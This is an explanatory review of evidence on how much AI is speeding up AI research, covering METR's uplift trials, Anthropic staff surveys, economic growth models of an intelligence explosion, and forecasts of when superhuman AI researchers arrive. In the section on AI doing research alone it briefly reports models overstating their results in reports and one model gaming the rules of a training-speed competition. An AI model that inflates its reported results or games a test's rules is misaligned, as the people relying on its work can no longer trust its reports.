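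The result became the standard argument against taking claims of AI productivity at face value. It is good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but weaker evidence about how much AI slows or speeds developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The likely results ranged from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% chance of a slowdown. The tools have also improved greatly since the METR study.

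METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers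 who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

The reason the trial failed suggests that AI had become useful, but the trial could not measure how useful. It also studied open-source software, whereas AI companies have better models and far more computing power, and do different work.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

AI companies often ask their employees how much AI helps them. An earlier Anthropic system card (the safety document released with a new model), quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among heavy users. By March 2026, the median in Anthropic's staff survey was 4x. Anthropic employees now speak informally of about 12x, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

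People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up tend to be too high. A person who uses AI all day never sees how long the same work would have taken without it, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People also tend to think of the tasks where AI helps most. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster. AI also leads people to take on work they would never have done by hand, and building an elaborate chart twenty times faster saves little if nobody needed the chart.

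The surveys have flaws too. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep using AI or to give it up altogether and have its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood, an AI safety research group, thought this very unlikely.

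Records of what employees produce are harder to inflate than opinions. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the figure and warns that it is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. To estimate the real gain, Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, uses a standard formula from economics:

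uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work and found that the uplift hardly changed.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
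|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Code quality is a bigger problem. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4. Also adjusting for AI helping most with unimportant code reduces the uplift to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute.

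By Greenblatt's formula, with research compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. This is probably why Anthropic could say in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace even though its staff reported an uplift of four.

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to the uplift that would explain it. Capabilities grow with both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and therefore squares the figure, which gives an uplift of four to nine. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly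 estimates an uplift of ten after several months at the faster pace. If this compounds, it would imply superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's figure of ten is close to the twelve that staff report, but the match is weaker support than it looks because Cotra thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and the staff reports are informal. Her figure is also far above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring, though better models and help with work other than coding may have made up the difference by October. Ten would be too high if Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, because researchers would then need less help from AI to reach the same pace.

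### AI doing research on its own

AI has performed poorly when left to do open-ended research alone, although an uplift of ten would suggest that it can do nearly everything a researcher does. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

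Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) set agents a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents worked on two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published, so they could not have learned the answers in training. They did all the engineering and wrote papers. The human researchers reviewed the papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues traced the problems to five kinds of failure, and saw the same five when they tried a second model with different software. They also recorded their predictions before the runs, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome. Two papers are a small sample, though, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question.

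The AI company Prime Intellect found something similar when it gave models a research task without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined ideas similar to those already published.

AI does much better when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. In the competition described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, and Claude Fable 5 excelled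 both at the task and at gaming its rules. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks was between a month and several years, and that the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

### How a company can speed up when its models can't do research alone

Suppose a researcher spends one day choosing an experiment and nine days building and running it. If AI makes the building and running ten times faster, the whole cycle takes 1.9 days instead of ten. The researcher can then test about five times as many ideas, even though AI contributed none of them. This fits Anthropic's description in April of an acceleration concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. It also fits The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna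 model*, which describes an AI doing a large piece of training work from a rather vague request.

If a researcher spends one day choosing a research direction for every nine days of engineering, AI that speeds up only the engineering can make research at most ten times faster. If choosing takes a quarter of the time, the limit is four times. To go further, companies would have to automate research judgment. That may be slow, because reinforcement learning works best when success is quick to check, and it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

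Another possibility is that Anthropic's unreleased models are already better at research than the ones in these tests. Companies can also spend much more on running models than ordinary users can. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that they have about 10,000 times as much computing power. In that case, Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues measured what outsiders could do with AI a few months ago, and the limit on what AI can do may already be rising.

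The doubling may also be limited to well-specified tasks, the only kind METR's estimate covers. Research judgment could still be improving at its old pace.

A few measurements could distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the unpublished-question test with a company's strongest internal model would show whether outside tests simply lag behind what companies have internally. Scores on METR's new tasks in designing evaluations, on which no model has yet produced anything useful, could provide a second trend to track alongside coding. If those scores start to rise as fast as coding scores, the case that human judgment sets the limit will be much weaker.

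AI companies already have some of the other data. Figures for how much computing power Anthropic uses in experiments would settle much of the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR. Records of how researchers divide their time would also help, because in Kwa's model a large shift away from coding means other work has become the bottleneck.

Better trials are possible too. METR has considered shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which each developer works either always or never with AI. A company could randomly give some teams last year's model for a month, though it would lose some progress. OpenAI's published evidence is much thinner. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers generate more than twice as many tokens (pieces of text) with GPT-5.6, but that measures how much they use AI rather than how much faster they work. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)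 placed all three models in that family below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Outside researchers can check for a speedup without a company's permission. In August 2026 METR published a study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had become more frequent since the arrival of language models. The capabilities index will provide another test as companies release more models. Cotra reasons that uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace. The pace should start to fall back if AI is mainly speeding up the engineering and nearing a ceiling, but rise further if AI is taking over the judgment as well.

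## Models that turn faster research into a date

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled does not give a date for superintelligence. The faster pace could fade, hold steady or feed on itself, and forecasters use mathematical models to work out which is most likely. Most of these models formalise Good's 1965 argument, which has three premises:

1. AI automates AI research, including the choice of what to try.
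2. Better AI does more research, or better research, than the AI before it.
3. Improvements do not become harder to find so quickly that this cancels out the extra research.

If all three are true, each round of improvement speeds up the next. The measurements at Anthropic mainly cover how much research AI already does. They are weaker evidence on whether ideas will run out, because that depends on many more rounds of improvement than anyone has observed.

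The most discussed version of the argument is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms, training methods and data while computing power stays fixed. Nobody would have to wait for new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this scenario.

Automation could speed up research greatly even if ideas do run out. Forethought, a research organisation, expects that a company with fully automated research could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would speed up sharply, then gradually slow. If the initial jump were big enough, it might be sufficient to reach superintelligence. Patel, who earlier in 2026 thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects automation to compress so much progress into a single year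 that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation use an equation of this form:

(dS/dt) / S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, roughly how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. The left side is the growth rate of S. R is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

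While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy chips. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, better software amounts to more researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S gives:

growth rate ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows two illustrative cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

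| | λ = 1, β = 0.7 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Time for five doublings (32-fold) | 21 months | 47 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 28 months | 15 years |

With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months. Software can't improve infinitely, so the equation must stop applying before then, perhaps because software approaches the best that the chips allow. With the values swapped, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on in the data on AI progress, because after one doubling the next takes about five months in the first case and seven in the second.

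### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from the past without knowing either number separately. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case:

λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

A field in which software doubled twice for every doubling of research effort would have a ratio of 2.

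Forethought gathered estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient, meaning it needs less computing power for the same performance. Efficiency doubled about every 15 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months and the cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that drop came from lower hardware prices and profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the ratio above 1.

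Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers, but the computing power those researchers had for experiments was growing too. If the extra experiments contributed to progress, research effort grew faster than headcount, and the true ratio is lower.

In a newer estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) starts from the same growth equation but rejects the assumption that better software is equivalent to more researchers. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and splits software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

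An explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, research stalls on the tasks that still need humans. Gains in capability alone would spread the same chips over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. Tadepalli calculates a separate ratio for each kind of progress, and both ratios have to exceed 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
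|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's from 2022, differ by an order of magnitude, so better data on this quantity would help more than better data on all the other quantities combined.

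The 49% is not a forecast. Tadepalli holds chips and human staff fixed, although both are growing, and this makes an explosion look less likely. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which makes an explosion look more likely. The capability figure is based on METR's time horizons and shares their weaknesses.

### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

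If AI supplies far more ideas and code but the number of chips for testing them stays the same, the pace of research depends on how well this extra labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour is useless without extra chips. At 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps but with diminishing returns. Far above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

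*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is a first attempt to estimate this elasticity, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. In the alternative model, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and the elasticity is about zero. For example, if researchers can only trust a test that uses 1% of the computing power of a full training run, each new generation of models needs bigger tests, and a fixed set of chips can run fewer of them.

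Nobody has established which model is closer to the truth. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reports that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion but calls the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they must.

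Even a moderate bottleneck considerably raises the value of λ/β needed for growth to accelerate. Suppose research effort combines labour and computing power in the proportions of Greenblatt's formula, 0.55 to 0.45, and computing power stays fixed. R then grows only as S^0.55, so λ/β must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is well below that.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the threshold would fall back to 1. Forethought responds similarly to the objection that each new model takes months to train, arguing that more efficient algorithms also shorten training. Whitfill and Cunningham note that companies also need the same chips to run AI researchers and train the next model. Moving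 chips to experiments therefore means fewer AI researchers or slower training.

METR's assessment of Anthropic does only a little to settle whether faster AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson, who works at Forethought, thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed, because Anthropic gained so much labour from about two years' worth of normal progress. Progress also doubled although training compute did not speed up, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without more chips. The doubling is still compatible with Davidson's preferred view, that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several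 times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way".

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson imagines a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Some past software progress may therefore have depended on training runs growing, and would not have happened on a fixed set of chips. How much this inflates estimates of λ/β depends on how companies measure their progress. Davidson guesses that they compare algorithms every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time, so the effect is probably small. Companies could settle the question by publishing the data.

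### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster uses the same ideas. Her first step is to ask how much faster algorithms must be improving if they account for all the extra progress. If they used to account for a share *a* of the total, the factor is:

(1 + a) / a

This gives 3 if algorithms used to account for half of progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

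Squaring the factor to get an uplift of 4 to 9 assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If labour instead has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, a factor of 3 requires an uplift of 7.4 rather than 9.

The last step allows for easy ideas running out sooner, so research effort has to grow faster just to hold the new pace. Suppose research labour and computing power for experiments each used to double every two years, and algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Research effort then has to grow 2.5 times as fast. If computing power keeps to its old trend, labour has to grow four times as fast, doubling every six months. Hiring still doubles labour only every two years, so AI has to supply the rest, and uplift has to double every eight months. If uplift began at 6.25 (2.5 squared), it would need to reach about 10.5 after half a year. These growth rates are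 invented, but they show how Cotra can get from a range of 4 to 9 to a current figure of about ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers at Anthropic live through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the figure by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of only seven is worth as much as having about 11 times the computing power for experiments. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing its best models. By similar reasoning, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. Tadepalli doubts that people at Anthropic would agree with either.

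OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Because the survey compared two AI models, the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, though not by much.

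Even if Cotra's figure of ten is right, it implies superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds. A model with a λ/β of 0.7 could also produce a period of tenfold uplift as AI takes over more of the work, and then a slowdown.

### Biological anchors and the models that followed

The growth equation describes what happens after automation. To forecast a date, modellers also have to estimate how much AI must improve before it can automate research. The best-known early attempt was Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, so called because it used the human brain as a reference point. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared computers with the computing power of a working brain. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system like the brain, and when someone could afford it. She counted better algorithms as extra computation, a combined measure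 called effective compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Cotra's date was probably too late because she underestimated one input, the rate at which algorithms would improve. In a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander says she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But she assumed, mainly on the basis of one paper about image recognition, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient.

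Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement but added AI's contribution to research. It divided AI research into many tasks and modelled how progress speeds up as AI takes over more of them. Its original estimate for AGI was 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with recent data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model by Epoch AI, gives 2034.

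### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, uses benchmarks instead of the human brain as its reference point. It estimates the effective compute needed for automated coding by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It then simulates progress many times, varying inputs such as growth in computing power and staff, how much experiments limit research, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Some of the input values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

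The simulation has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches a length that the forecaster considers enough for an Automated Coder. It allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI along the way, and for doublings that become easier at longer horizons.
2. **Automating research taste.** The model estimates how long AI takes to get from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The main factors are how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves.
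3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research and improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. Some simulations take months to get from SAR to superintelligence. In others the explosion fizzles out, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

Coding becomes less important in the third stage because a company with unlimited code still has limited computing power for experiments. Better taste helps by getting more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research uplift shorter than the last. This happens in 38% of simulations. Tadepalli's figure is 49%, but it describes a different kind of progress. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, close to the slowing case in the earlier table. Simulated takeoffs can still be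 fast without shortening doublings from taste alone, because the AI Futures Model lets computing power grow.

The model is much cruder when it extends its forecast from AI research to other skills. The group calls its dates for general abilities very rough, so the model is more informative about when AI will automate AI research than about when AI will outperform lawyers or surgeons.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

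The model behind *AI 2027* gave an earlier date. With median inputs and shortening doubling times, it predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model gave December 2031 with Lifland's inputs. About two of the five years' difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns in this period, so a twofold uplift would have made software improve twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated early uplift. Changes to the other inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on experiments each added about a year.

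Most of this change came from correcting the model, not from new evidence about AI. Lifland then moved his own median later than the model's, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo still intuitively favoured earlier dates, but he mostly deferred to the model and gave a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo and colleagues had added new models and METR's revised tasks, and now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. This change, which was a judgment rather than a measurement, removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

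In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added another way to date the Automated Coder. They no longer wanted to rely so heavily on time horizons, because no one knows what horizon is long enough. Their preferred alternative extrapolates coding uplift. Since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

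months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These estimates give a date 21 months away, in May 2028. The date is very sensitive to the current uplift, which is hard to measure.

| Starting estimate, August 2026 | Current uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
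|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's trial | 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Anthropic staff survey, with the group's adjusted doubling time | 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project had tried not to look at the results while choosing its inputs, but admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Because the same person guessed the inputs for all three methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

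In August, the group's overall forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed widely, especially in the later years. They all assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

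### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They all now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

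They used several methods, most of them much simpler than the full model.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
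| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can produce an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than a year apart. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late. Most of them also rely on METR's report and Anthropic's own data on staff and automation, so an error in that evidence would shift several dates in the same direction.

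The earliest date comes from keeping only the full-model simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Before METR's report, fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations did, so this filter selects for inputs that make AI improve unusually fast. That is the right way to learn from the speedup if it is real and comes from AI, but the filter keeps the wrong simulations if much of the speedup came from extra computing power for experiments. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026 moves the date later, but implies that the speedup has grown very quickly since then.

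The estimate of 1.7 also depends on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, points out that there is much less public evidence for that guess than for the total of 1.9.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. They also tried to explain why events had differed so much from their model's predictions, but found no firm explanation. Without one, it is hard to know whether to adjust the model's inputs or its structure.

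### The model's record

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At the 65% pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75% as more data came in, and by August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

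The grade depends partly on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% in February, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Some events in the scenario had not happened by August. For example, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 in the scenario, but the group saw no sign of this.

In November the group said that AI's contribution to progress, or uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. According to 凤凰网, a recreation of the scenario's trends reaches a 1.7-fold speedup only around April 2027. This doesn't contradict the earlier grades, which covered many measures, such as benchmark scores. But in August uplift had been far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Either uplift grew extremely fast over the autumn, or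 at least one of the August and November estimates was badly wrong.

Other evidence still points to slower progress than in *AI 2027*. Naam compared the task lengths in the scenario with those companies report from real work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

### Critics and replies

In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal examined the code and assumptions of the original *AI 2027* timelines model. Titotal disputed whether the model supported its conclusions and whether the group should have published it in such an unpolished state. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted a few mistakes and poor communication, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. They rejected the main criticism and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

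Later events partly support both sides. The December 2025 model moved the date by years, largely because the group found serious faults in the old one. But METR's estimate of the speedup is closer to the original scenario than to the corrected model's forecasts. A poor model can still produce a roughly correct forecast, and correcting the model does not guarantee better forecasts.

Tadepalli's main objection to the November update concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. If an SAR arrives in mid-2027 and TED-AI before 2028, AI would have to go from mastering its own development to mastering nearly every kind of mental work within months. People who expect later dates often argue that this step requires data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR studied only AI research at one company, so Tadepalli argues that its report should not change the mind of anyone who already doubted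 this step.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have largely closed the gap on public benchmarks even though its research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If a head start in automated research were already decisive, Google DeepMind should have found it difficult to catch up. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have much stronger unreleased models.

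Mowshowitz accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many forecasters changed their forecasts a lot in November because they had ignored earlier evidence, including what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

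## What experts, forecasters and prediction platforms expect

Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Most survey respondents expect AI to match humans much later, often by decades. Surveys draw on far more people than forecasting models do, but their results depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded. They also go out of date quickly. The main surveys all predate METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, and one of the most quoted is more than 13 years old.

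### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom published their survey in 2016 but collected the answers between November 2012 and about May 2013. They asked in what year the chance of machines that could do most human professions would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The 2040 figure depends heavily on one group. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Their median was 2040, compared with 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and the field's most-cited authors. The groups disagreed even more about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. People from the Oxford conferences gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within 30 years, while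 the most-cited authors gave 50%.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. The paper came out in October 2025, but the 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. All had published at leading AI venues the year before. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey and offered each respondent $50, and 15% of those it contacted replied.

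The respondents gave unaided machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the 50% date was 2060.

### How one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

The same survey's median date for full automation of all occupations was 2116, which is hard to reconcile with its median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so those machines should also be able to do every job.

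Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts does not show that individual AI researchers contradict themselves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions to participants at random, so the gap probably comes from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups.

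Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation also requires economic deployment. The wording of the questions does not support this explanation, because both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they point out two differences between the questions that might matter. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably leads people to give a later date than thinking about tasks in general. The gap was also more than sixty years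 in 2016 and 2022, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

The answers to the two questions are much closer at the early end. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, so for someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival, the gap is ten years rather than 69.

A smaller change in wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of a development, and the other half gave its probability by fixed years. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers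 asked.

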